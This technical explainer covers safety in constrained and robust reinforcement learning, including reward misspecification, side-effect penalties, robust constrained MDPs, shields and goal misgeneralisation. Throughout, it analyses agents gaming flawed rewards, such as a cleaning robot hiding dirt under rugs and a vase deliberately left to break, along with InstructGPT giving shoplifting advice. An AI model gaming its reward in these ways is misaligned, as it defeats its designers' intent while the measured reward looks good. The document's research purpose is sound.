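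Unlike picking the highest-scoring of several outputs, training responds to the size of a score advantage as well as the order of the scores. In the two-output example, suppose that training maximises expected reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the unsafe output by exp(β × its score advantage). If the advantage is 1 point, the probability of the unsafe output rises from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent when β is 1, to 60 per cent when β is 5, and to 99.6 per cent when β is 10. If the advantage is 0.001, the probability stays at about 1 per cent in all three cases, although taking the best of 100 outputs would select the unsafe one 63 per cent of the time. Training with a KL penalty is therefore less sensitive to tiny errors in the reward, but it can amplify large ones just as strongly.

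*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes work that trains a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-N would have selected. If the selected outputs included safety hacking, the model would presumably learn that too. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) analyses training a model for later best-of-N use, and finds that this training reinforces rare high-scoring outputs without penalising the other N − 1 attempts.

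In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a theorem about training that resembles the tail condition, though it involves no safety test. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than any exponential decay would allow, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying very close to the original model and scoring no better than it on the true reward. If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent, weakening the KL penalty improves the true reward. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward.

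The most direct evidence from training concerns estimates of future cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared these estimates with actual costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low during training in both algorithms they examined, CPO and a version of the Lagrangian method.

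An agent tends to favour actions whose costs it has underestimated, even if the cost function is correct and the estimation errors are zero on average. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability. An algorithm that picks the lower estimate will get an 8 three times out of four, so the average estimate for its choice is 9. Unsafe actions with high rewards can then look safe, and the algorithm builds later estimates on the same error. Gao, Ding and colleagues reduced violations by storing unsafe states in a memory and adding an extra cost to states that resemble them.

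Measuring real costs during training helps with some errors in a learned cost model but not others. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains teams of agents inside a learned simulator that predicts costs, and sets the Lagrange multiplier from costs measured in the real environment. This still works if the simulator predicts half the true cost everywhere. But if the simulator predicts no cost for an unsafe action, the policy could remain unsafe however large the multiplier grows, because any multiplier times zero is zero. Designers would at least see that the measured cost stayed above the limit, which they would miss if the learned predictions were their only measure of safety.

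Designers can also correct the cost model during training as the policy changes. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator labels short segments of behaviour as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm requests new labels when the policy reaches unfamiliar states. A segment counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. The learned cost can therefore mark a safe state as unsafe if it often appears near unsafe ones, but with enough correct labels it never marks an unsafe state as safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, any policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within the limit on the true cost. In practice, a neural network has to generalise from limited labels, so it can make both kinds of mistake.

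### Misspecified costs in control tasks

Errors in a constraint don't always make an agent unsafe. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that had to reach a goal without crossing a forbidden disc. When the researchers added noise to its measurements of the distance to danger, it stopped short of the goal, probably because every point on a path has to pass the safety test, so one false alarm can block the whole path. When they gave it accurate distances but a wrong model of its own speed, it planned a safe path and then broke the constraints in three runs out of five.

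Hand-written costs can also be wrong, but standard benchmarks reveal little about this. Safety Gym, for instance, measures safety with the same cost function it gives agents, so a harm missing from that function can't appear in the results. Hand-written costs also tend to be simple. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses costs for collisions, speed, height, contact with the ground and leaving a permitted area. Its speed cost is the same however far the agent exceeds the limit, so an agent that is allowed a few steps above the limit has no reason to go only slightly too fast.

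Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an example of a hand-written penalty that causes the harm it was meant to prevent. In their gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. To discourage side effects, the designers also penalise any difference between the current state and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent takes it off the belt, collects the reward, and then puts it back so that it breaks and the penalties stop.

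Other versions of the penalty failed in other ways. Penalizing differences from the starting state led an agent to take a dish of sushi off a belt before a customer could eat it. In the box task from "AI Safety Gridworlds", a penalty based only on whether the agent could return to an earlier state was equally high for the quick route and the careful one, so the agent still pushed the box into the corner. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the vase problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that this removes the agent's incentive to undo any effect, including those it should undo, such as leaving a door open. The paper suggests changing the reward instead, so that the agent earns points for as long as the vase is intact.

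These gridworlds were designed to expose bad incentives, and they use penalties rather than strict limits. Experience with real equipment suggests that hand-written constraints can also be too strict. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), engineers and building managers wrote a long list of constraints before the live trials. Some conflicted, and at times the controller had no permitted action. The team found the conflicts and relaxed the constraints with the help of cooling experts.

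Trial and error of this kind may catch many mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in published reward functions for self-driving cars, perhaps because researchers had already noticed and removed them. The engineers could see at once that the cooling controller had stopped producing actions. But in the vase example, the penalty falls to zero when the vase breaks, so designers who monitored only the reward and the penalty would see nothing wrong.

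## Why do constraints and robustness interfere with each other?

Constraints and robustness can interfere with each other even when the reward and cost functions are both correct. A computer can solve a small constrained MDP exactly, and a small robust MDP efficiently if the uncertainty set is rectangular, but a problem that combines the two can be much harder than either. In addition, the best policy within a cost limit usually leaves no margin, so it can exceed the limit when conditions change.

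### Two worst cases for one policy

Solving a robust constrained MDP means finding the policy with the highest worst-case return among those that stay within the cost limit in every environment in the uncertainty set. The environment that lowers return the most may not be the one that raises cost the most, so designers have to consider a separate worst case for each. The policy has to be good enough for both environments, even though only one can be real.

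*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* illustrates the conflict with a two-state example. The agent earns reward in one state, but the constraint requires it to spend time in the other. The agent could be a machine that is either working or being serviced. It earns 1 for each minute of work. In each of those minutes, it can keep working or request service, and a request succeeds with a probability somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. After a minute of service, it returns to work. The designers want to maximise work but require a minimum amount of service, which is a cost limit with the sign reversed.

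Suppose the machine requests service in a share x of its working minutes, each request succeeds with probability g, and γ is 0.5. With u = x × g, the discounted totals are

work = 4 ÷ (2 + u)

service = 2u ÷ (2 + u)

If the designers know g, total work and total service always add up to 2, so each extra unit of service means one less unit of work. If they know only the range, they have to use a different g for each total. Work is lowest when requests succeed 75 per cent of the time, because the machine then leaves work most often, while service is lowest when they succeed 25 per cent of the time.

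| Share of working minutes with a request | Guaranteed work | Guaranteed service |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 42% | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 1.45 | 0.22 |

Demanding that a limit hold in every environment rules out policies that would satisfy it in the expected one. Suppose the designers require 0.1 units of service. If they know that requests succeed half the time, any policy that requests service in at least 21 per cent of working minutes is acceptable, and the best one achieves 1.90 units of work. If they must allow for the whole range of success rates, the minimum rises to 42 per cent and the guaranteed work falls to 1.73 units. If they require 0.3 units of service, policies that request it in more than 71 per cent of working minutes are still acceptable when the success rate is known to be half. No policy meets that requirement across the whole range, because even constant requests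 guarantee only 0.22 units.

### Why no price gives the right policy

Lagrangian training would put a price λ on service and maximise

guaranteed work + λ × (guaranteed service − 0.1)

The duality gap, which is zero in a single known environment, is positive in the machine example.

Constraints and robustness interfere because guaranteeing performance over a range of environments changes the shape of the trade-off between service and work. Let v be the service that a policy guarantees. In a known environment, the corresponding work is 2 − v, a straight line. Over the range of environments, the guaranteed work is (2 − v) ÷ (1 + v), a curve that sags below the straight line joining its ends. For any Lagrange multiplier on the service requirement, the best policy lies where a line of matching slope touches the curve from above, which can happen only at an end. The best policy therefore switches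 from never requesting service to always requesting it when the multiplier rises past about 2.45, where both policies score 1.755. The policy that meets the requirement exactly, with requests in 42 per cent of working minutes, scores 1.727 for any multiplier, so the duality gap is about 0.027.

In the office robot example, the right policy at least ties with both extremes at the right penalty weight, but in the machine example, the right policy is strictly worse than one of the extremes at every penalty weight.

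The paper reports a gap of 21/22 for a service requirement of 1. No policy can guarantee that much service, so this problem has no solution, but the paper's formulas also give a positive gap for requirements that policies can meet. The gap depends on how uncertain the environment is. If requests could succeed anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the time, a requirement of 0.02 would give a gap of about 0.058.

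The usual proof of a zero duality gap averages two policies' occupancy measures. It fails here because a policy that reproduces the average in one environment generally doesn't reproduce it in the others. Earlier Lagrangian methods for robust constrained problems assumed a zero gap. A positive gap doesn't prove that these methods fail, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* acknowledges, but it removes the argument that they must succeed.

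### How training can stall

Even with the Lagrange multiplier fixed, finding the best policy can be difficult. Policy gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, so they can stop at a policy that every small change makes worse. Suppose the multiplier on the service constraint is 2.8. Always requesting service then scores 1.80, and never requesting it scores 1.72. But requesting it in 10 per cent of minutes scores only 1.717, so training that starts with no requests stays there. In this case the Lagrangian method eventually moves training away from that policy, because it keeps raising the multiplier while the machine gets too little service. Once the multiplier passes 3, the first small step towards requesting service raises the score.

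*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* gives an example in which adjusting the weight on the constrained cost may not help. The agent has two actions and faces one of two possible environments. It has to minimise a main cost while keeping the constrained cost below a limit. The first environment is always worse for the main cost, and the second is always worse for the constrained cost. Suppose the agent always takes the second action. Switching to the first action in some state would reduce the main cost in the first environment but raise the constrained cost in the second. With a weight of 1, these effects cancel in every state, so the gradient gives no direction for improvement and training stops, even though always taking the first action would give a lower combined cost.

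A small change to the example turns this flat point into a trap, where every nearby policy is worse and training moves towards the bad policy from all sides. The paper proves that such traps exist for every discount factor γ, and that the combined cost in the trap can exceed the lowest possible by at least 3γ ÷ (16(1 − γ)). With γ at 0.9, that is about 1.7, where each total cost is at most 10. The trap can also occur at the optimal Lagrange multiplier, so finding the right multiplier doesn't guarantee finding the right policy. In a single environment, policy gradient avoids such traps as long as training has some probability of starting in each state.

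### The epigraph method and its withdrawn guarantee

To avoid adding conflicting gradients, the same paper proposes a method based on the epigraph form, a standard way of rewriting a constrained problem. It treats the main cost as one more cost with a limit, and looks for the lowest limit y that some acceptable policy can meet:

1. Set y to the middle of the range of possible values.
2. For each cost, find the worst environment and measure how far the cost exceeds its limit there.
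3. Change the policy to reduce only the largest excess, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
4. If no cost exceeds its limit any longer, lower y. Otherwise raise it. Then start again with half the range.

Each change follows the gradient of a single cost in a single environment, so opposing gradients can't cancel in a sum. The method is computationally demanding because it has to evaluate every cost in its worst environment at every step and repeat the whole search for each value of y.

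The paper tested the method on three groups of randomly generated problems, each with five cost limits. The first group had five possible environments, the second had a KL uncertainty set, and the third had a single environment. In results averaged over ten runs, the method quickly found policies that respected the limits and had a low main cost in all three groups. The Lagrangian method failed to find an acceptable policy with the KL set, and a version that averaged its successive policies failed with the five environments.

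An erratum has since withdrawn the paper's main theorem, that the method always finds a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, explains the mistake. The proof had to show that wherever the policy isn't optimal, some small change improves it. It considered the worst environments one at a time, but several can be equally bad at once. If a step to the left improves the policy in one of them and a step to the right improves it in another, both slopes can be steep and still average to zero, and no small step helps in both.

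Kitamura and colleagues show that this can happen in a problem with three states, two possible environments and no cost limit. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. If training starts from the second policy with small enough steps, the policy never moves more than three step sizes from where it started. Following one gradient at a time therefore stops gradients from cancelling within a sum, but training can still get stuck between two environments.

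### Why a better algorithm may not exist

The same paper proves that the difficulty isn't limited to gradient methods. It is NP-hard to find a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP, or even to decide whether any policy satisfies all the limits, including when the uncertainty set is finite and rectangular. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, as a robust MDP. With γ at 0.9, no efficient method can always come within about 0.37 of the best worst-case cost, on a scale from 0 to 10, unless P = NP.

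| Environment | Cost limits | Efficient method for a nearly optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| One, known | Several | Yes, a linear programme |
| Rectangular uncertainty set | None | Yes, robust backups |
| Rectangular uncertainty set | Several | None in general, unless P = NP |

These statements concern policies that depend only on the current state. The last row describes the hardest cases, and many practical problems may be easier.

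Kitamura and colleagues also find that following the gradient does lead to a nearly optimal policy under either of two conditions, if training starts in every state with some probability. The first is that each policy has only one worst environment (set of transition probabilities). The second is that one of a policy's worst environments gives the highest future cost for every state and action, so a change that improves the policy in that environment improves it in all of them. Ordinary constrained MDPs meet the first condition because their transition probabilities don't vary. Rectangular robust MDPs without cost limits meet the second. Adding several cost limits to a rectangular problem can violate both conditions, because each limit may have its own worst environment.

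### Rectified updates

The method proposed in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* also does without a price. It keeps a record of the best acceptable policy so far and uses that policy's return as a target. At each step it calculates the worst-case values of the current policy and does one of three things:

- If the policy misses a constraint by more than a small tolerance, it changes the policy to improve that constraint alone.
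- If the policy meets the constraints but its return is below the target, it changes the policy to improve the return alone.
- If the policy meets both, it records the policy and sets the target to its return.

An older method, CRPO, already alternated between improving reward and satisfying constraints, but it did not save its best acceptable policy and tended to oscillate near the constraint limit.

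The new method guarantees that after T steps, the lost return is at most a term that shrinks with the square root of T plus a term proportional to c, the largest difference between any two environments in the set. The tolerance on the constraints includes a term of the same kind. A first version of the paper overstated the guarantee by leaving out the term proportional to c, and a public review discussion exposed the error. More training can't remove this term, so the guarantee is strongest for small uncertainty sets, where designers need robustness least. Given the hardness result, a sharper proof is unlikely to eliminate the term for every problem.

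In experiments, the rectified method produced the intended caution. In a small gridworld, the agent trained on firm ground, but the designers allowed for slippery ground, where it might slip into an obstacle. CRPO learned the shortest path, which ran past the obstacles, while the rectified method learned a longer path that stayed within the cost limit on slippery ground too. When a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, both methods learned to reach the goal under normal gravity. With gravity 20 per cent stronger, the rectified method exceeded the speed limit much less than CRPO. In a third test, a simulated robot had to run within a limit on energy use. It ran fastest when trained with a robust method without constraints, but it broke the limit. The rectified method and a robust Lagrangian method both kept to the limit, and the rectified method got more reward.

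### Drawing a policy at random

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* proves that the duality gap is zero if some policy satisfies the constraints with some margin. This doesn't contradict the two-state example, because the paper allows a different set of policies. The agent draws one deterministic policy from a fixed list at the start of each episode and follows it until the end. The value of this mixture is the average of the worst-case values of the policies on the list.

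In the machine example, a draw that selects "always request service" 45 per cent of the time and "never request it" 55 per cent of the time guarantees 0.1 units of service and 1.755 units of work. This is exactly the value that the Lagrangian method gave but no single policy could reach. Averaging values this way replaces the sag in the trade-off curve with a straight line. Mixing the two choices minute by minute in the same proportions guarantees only 1.71 units of work.

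However, the machine gets no service in 55 per cent of episodes, so such a mixture is acceptable only where the average over episodes is what matters. The single policy at 42 per cent does 0.027 fewer units of work but meets the requirement in expectation in every episode.

A zero duality gap also doesn't make the problem easy to solve, because the method must still find the best deterministic policy for each weight on the constraint. In ordinary and robust MDPs, an algorithm can find the best policy by repeatedly choosing the best action in each state according to its current estimates. The paper proves that no update rule of this kind works in general for problems that combine robustness with constraints, because each action's value depends on two worst cases, and both depend on the whole policy.

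It does solve one special class of problems, in which an opponent takes control with probability β at every step and can send the agent to any state, including a failure state where it earns no reward and makes no progress towards any requirement. A jump to the failure state is the worst outcome for the reward and for every constraint, so the two opponents always choose the same move. The problem becomes ordinary constrained RL with the discount factor reduced from γ to γ(1 − β), so the agent plans over a shorter period.

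The paper tested this on a simulated racing car, with limits on driving too slowly and too close to the edge of the track. It reduced the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.925 and 0.90, equivalent to a β of about 3 and 5 per cent respectively. The resulting policies kept to the limits under larger changes in engine power, inertia, braking and steering than the policy trained with 0.95 did. They also earned more reward under some changes in steering. Lowering the discount factor is an easy way to add robustness, but the theory justifies it only where a single kind of failure is worst for both the reward and every constraint.

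### Errors in what the agent observes

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies constrained agents whose observations are slightly wrong. It starts from the argument that a policy that earns more reward than the best policy within the limit must break the limit, since otherwise it would itself be the best one. Any observation error that raises an optimal agent's reward therefore makes it unsafe.

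They also prove that, if the agent can switch at random between ways of behaving and breaking the limit would earn more reward, the optimal policy's expected cost equals the limit exactly. If the cost were any lower, the agent could earn more by taking a rewarding but unsafe course slightly more often. Maximising reward under a fixed limit therefore removes the margin that a robust policy needs. The office robot that takes its shortcut one time in four uses its whole allowance of broken vases, so any error that makes it take the shortcut slightly more often puts it over the limit.

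Liu, Guo and colleagues trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots to run fast within a speed limit or to circle inside a safe area. They then altered the agents' observations within a small range to raise either the cost or the reward. The table compares standard constrained training with training that included the cost-raising alterations from the start.

| Task and training | Reward, no errors | Cost, no errors | Cost, cost-raising errors | Cost, reward-raising errors |
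|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car running, standard | 561 | 0.2 | 184 | 184 |
| Car running, trained with errors | 506 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged robot running, standard | 703 | 1.3 | 66 | 121 |
| Four-legged robot running, trained with errors | 615 | 0 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car circling, standard | 447 | 1.3 | 39 | 89 |
| Car circling, trained with errors | 270 | 0 | 1.4 | 9.0 |

With standard training, errors chosen only to raise the reward did at least as much damage in these three tasks as errors chosen to raise the cost. The errors that raise the reward are also harder to notice. The running car's reward rose from 561 to 625 while it broke its limits, so an operator who watched only the reward would have thought it was doing better than usual.

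The standard agents had almost no cost before the errors, so a low measured cost is weak evidence of a wide margin. A car just below the speed limit and a car at half the limit both incur no cost, but a small error in measured speed can put only the first over the limit.

Training with errors in the observations restored most of the safety but reduced the reward. Even when tested without errors, the agents in the table lost between 10 and 40 per cent of their reward, and a circling drone lost 56 per cent. Staying safe requires keeping some distance from the boundary, and in the circling tasks the most rewarding path lies outside it.

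Methods for making reward robust did not reliably make safety robust. One established technique trains a policy to act similarly on true and altered observations. With it, the four-legged running robot kept its full reward, but its cost under the chosen errors was 71 to 123, no better than with standard training. Errors designed to disrupt an agent's behaviour as much as possible often failed to raise its cost, probably because an agent that performs badly may never get near the danger. Random errors were also a poor substitute for the chosen errors in training. The running car trained on random errors still reached a cost of 184 under the chosen ones.

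### Shields for uncertain dynamics

A shield can let dangerous actions through if its designers estimate transition probabilities from data and treat the estimates as exact. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) instead uses transitions sampled in advance to calculate, for each safety-relevant probability, a range that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield must then enforce the safety limit for every combination of values in those ranges, which together form the uncertainty set.

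The limit applies to the probability that the agent ever breaks a safety rule, and the shield treats this probability as a budget:

1. The budget starts at the highest acceptable probability of breaking the rule.
2. Before each action, the agent proposes how to divide the remaining budget among the states that might follow. A state in which the agent has already broken the rule takes a full budget of 1, and every other state needs at least the risk that remains there under the safest behaviour.
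3. The shield allows the action only if the average budget after it, in the worst environment of the set, is no more than the current budget. If the agent acts at random, the average also covers its possible choices.

Suppose the office robot may break a vase with a probability of at most 5 per cent over a whole job. After 100 fast stops without a skid, its designers know only that the chance of a skid is below about 3 per cent. Driving fast past one shelf could then use up 3 of those 5 percentage points. With about 2 points left, the robot can drive fast past a second shelf only about two times in three, and must be careful for the rest of the job. After 1,000 stops without a skid, the bound is 0.3 per cent, and the robot can drive fast past 17 shelves.

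Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this shield allows every policy that is safe throughout the uncertainty set and no others. An earlier shield for uncertain dynamics was safe but blocked many harmless policies. In their experiments, the new shield kept agents safe in environments with unknown dynamics, while shields based on single estimates sometimes did not. The agents' returns were lower at first because the ranges were wide, but recovered to a strong level as the number of samples grew.

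The shield avoids the conflict between two opponents because only safety has to hold in the worst case. The agent learns to maximise its return in the environment it actually meets, so the policy doesn't have to account for a second worst case. This leaves the return without a guarantee, which may be a good trade-off where a poor result is only disappointing but an accident is much worse.

The guarantee accounts for uncertainty about the dynamics but assumes that they stay fixed. Collecting more samples on a dry floor therefore makes the shield less cautious when the floor becomes wet. Designers who expect such a change have to either widen the ranges in advance, which somewhat reduces return on the dry floor, or collect new samples and recompute the shield before the robot resumes work.

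## What happens to a misspecified reward when the environment changes?

The conflicts between constraints and robustness arise even when the reward is right. If the reward is wrong, a change of environment can also turn a harmless error into a serious one. Suppose the office robot trains in a building with bare floors. It can't hide dirt there, so the sensor reading equals the true reward in every state it can reach, and no test in that building would reveal a fault. If the designers then move it to a building with rugs and it keeps learning, it will find that hiding dirt under them earns more reward than removing it.

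The faulty sensor and the change of building both contributed to this failure. "AI Safety Gridworlds" would class it as a specification problem because the two reward functions differ. But they differ only in states that training never included, so designers could try to make the agent treat its reward as uncertain in unfamiliar states.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that designers write as evidence about the reward they want. They assume that designers choose a proxy because it produces good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If the true reward is T, the probability that the designers write the proxy P is proportional to

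exp(β × the expected true return, in the training environment, of an agent that follows P)

where a larger β means more careful designers. The agent knows the proxy and the training environment, so it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each candidate for T is.

Suppose the robot's training building has carpets but no wet paint. Driving over a carpet saves one of the five minutes and raises the return from 5.90 to 6.56. The designers wrote no penalty for driving on either surface. The robot starts with even odds that driving on each surface is harmless or does damage worth 3 points. With β at 2, the inference gives:

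| Surface | Chance of writing no penalty if driving is harmless | Chance of writing no penalty if driving does damage | Resulting probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 79% | 1% | 1% |
| Wet paint | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If driving damaged the carpets, leaving out a penalty for it would have cut the true return in training to 3.56, so careful designers would almost certainly have included one. A penalty for wet paint would have changed nothing in training, so we can't infer from its absence whether the robot should avoid wet paint.

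Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handle this uncertainty by sampling candidate reward functions and planning for the worst of them, because maximising the average reward would ignore how much the candidates disagree. This is reward-robust RL with a set of reward functions that depends on the training environment. The designers don't have to list the states in which their proxy might be wrong.

Inverse Reward Design tested its method in a gridworld called Lavaland, where the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Because it has no lava, the designer forgets to account for lava in the proxy reward, but lava covers 5 per cent of the test maps. Robots that followed the proxy as written drove into the lava more often than robots that used the method to infer what the designer wanted. In another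 version, two sensors agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that used the method and planned cautiously went to the target that both sensors recognised.

The hardest version had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The inference still worked well when the designer fitted the reward directly to these numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could easily mistake lava for the target. Because the labels are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, it was harder for the inference to find a reward that matched the intended behaviour and to judge how uncertain that reward was.

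Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava if both were new to it. The office robot would likewise leave the rugs alone, even when it had to lift one to clean. The method also requires the true reward to be among the candidates, which were all weighted sums of features in these experiments. In principle, the candidates can be more general. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that one can assign each candidate a prior probability and approximately update that probability.

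### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

Suppose instead that the sensor can't be fooled, but in every training room the dirt is by the window. The robot may learn to drive to the window rather than look for dirt, because both behaviors earn the same reward. In a building where the dirt is by the door, it drives to the window and leaves the dirt behind.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title term for cases in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal despite correct feedback in training. The feedback was incomplete because it fitted more than one goal.

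*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that distinguishes goal misgeneralization from a misspecified reward. The test measures how the agent scores in the new environment on the reward used to train it.

| Robot in the new building | Sensor reward | True reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the dirt under a rug | High | Low | Purposeful |
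| Drives to the window and ignores the dirt | Low | Low | Purposeful |
| Bumps around the room | Low | Low | Aimless |

The first robot has a misspecified reward, the second has learned the wrong goal, and the third is merely incompetent.

The test works only if the training reward has a definite value in the new environment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward fits either goal.

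Training records can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have seen few harmful requests in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But its developers had told raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded such advice, in which case the feedback itself was wrong.

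### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. During training, the coin was worth 10 points and was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

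One experiment made the end wall passable to test what the agent had learned to seek. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so running through it didn't match even the agent's own estimates. A visible coin made no clear difference to those estimates.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels and tried to correct the failure. Their method uses images from the new levels, without any rewards, to produce two guesses about what earned the reward in training: reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end.

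| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two guesses | 65.42% |
| Maximises the guess that a person picked | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than one that always moves right, and its small lead probably came from avoiding obstacles. Like inverse reward design, the method keeps several rewards that fit the training data, and one answer from a person was enough to choose between them. But the last agent also trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the evidence comes from its developers' tests on one game.

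### Would a better reward, a constraint or wider training have helped?

The reward in CoinRun was already correct, so a better one would not have helped. The agent never trained on levels with the coin elsewhere, so rewriting the reward for those levels would not have changed its training.

A constraint would probably have failed for the same reason. Suppose the designers had added a cost for reaching the end without the coin. Because the coin was always at the end during training, a trained agent would hardly ever have incurred this cost, and the constraint's Lagrange multiplier would have fallen to zero. A shield could have enforced such a rule in the new levels, but only if the designers had foreseen that the coin might move. These are inferences from how the methods work, since the experiments tested more varied training, not constraints or shields.

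More varied training did help. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. The original 100,000 levels already differed in many ways, but not in the position of the coin. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields against monsters after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter.

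*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why rare examples may not be enough. Suppose the dirt lies by the window in 99 training rooms out of 100. A robot that always drives to the window loses only 1 per cent of the best average return, so training that stops within 1 per cent of the best may settle on that behaviour. The paper proves a general version of this result for any training that approximately maximises average return.

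One proposal is to minimise the agent's largest regret across environments, where regret is the difference between the best possible return in an environment and the return the agent gets. In the unusual room, the robot's regret is the full 5.9, so an adversary that looks for high regret will select such rooms for training until the robot learns to find the dirt. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible provably gets a return within ε of the best under any mix of the available environments.

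Maximising the worst-case return, as in a robust MDP, doesn't give this protection. If one room is locked, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so the robot that drives to the window scores the same as the one that cleans. Every policy has zero regret in the locked room, because none could have done better there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games, varying the share of training levels in which the intended and unintended goals require different behaviour. Agents trained on randomly sampled levels learned the unintended goal until this share reached about 10 per cent in two games and 1 per cent in the third. The strongest regret-based method avoided this in all three games at every share tested, down to 1 in 100,000, but it required the best possible return for each level as an input. When it used an estimate of that return instead, it did worse than random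 sampling in the most complex game.

Correcting an agent's training later may leave traces of the old goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, many of them first for one object and then for another. They then offered the agents 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that never appeared in training. The choices were consistent enough that a score fitted to each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Preferences learned in the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned reward.

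Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from an agent's training history. But their agents usually followed shape more than colour, while the agent that chose the yellow gem did the opposite, so such predictions may not hold across networks and tasks.

### Robust pursuit of a wrong reward

Making a policy robust to changed dynamics preserves its ability to earn the reward it was trained on. If that reward is misspecified, robustness can make the outcome worse.

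Experiments support part of this argument. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was getting, and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which usually does less damage than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

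The claim that robust training can cause such an outcome is an inference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that it can, but they don't test it, and the agent with the partner wasn't trained both with and without robustness for comparison.

For example, suppose the rug lies beyond the shelf and the floor is wet. With ordinary training, the cleaning robot drives fast, breaks down in about 30 of 100 jobs, and hides the dirt in the other 70. With robust training, it drives slowly and hides the dirt in all 100. Breakdowns are expensive, but they bring somebody to the room who may notice the dirt. After robust training, no breakdown brings anyone in, and the sensor reports all 100 rooms as clean.

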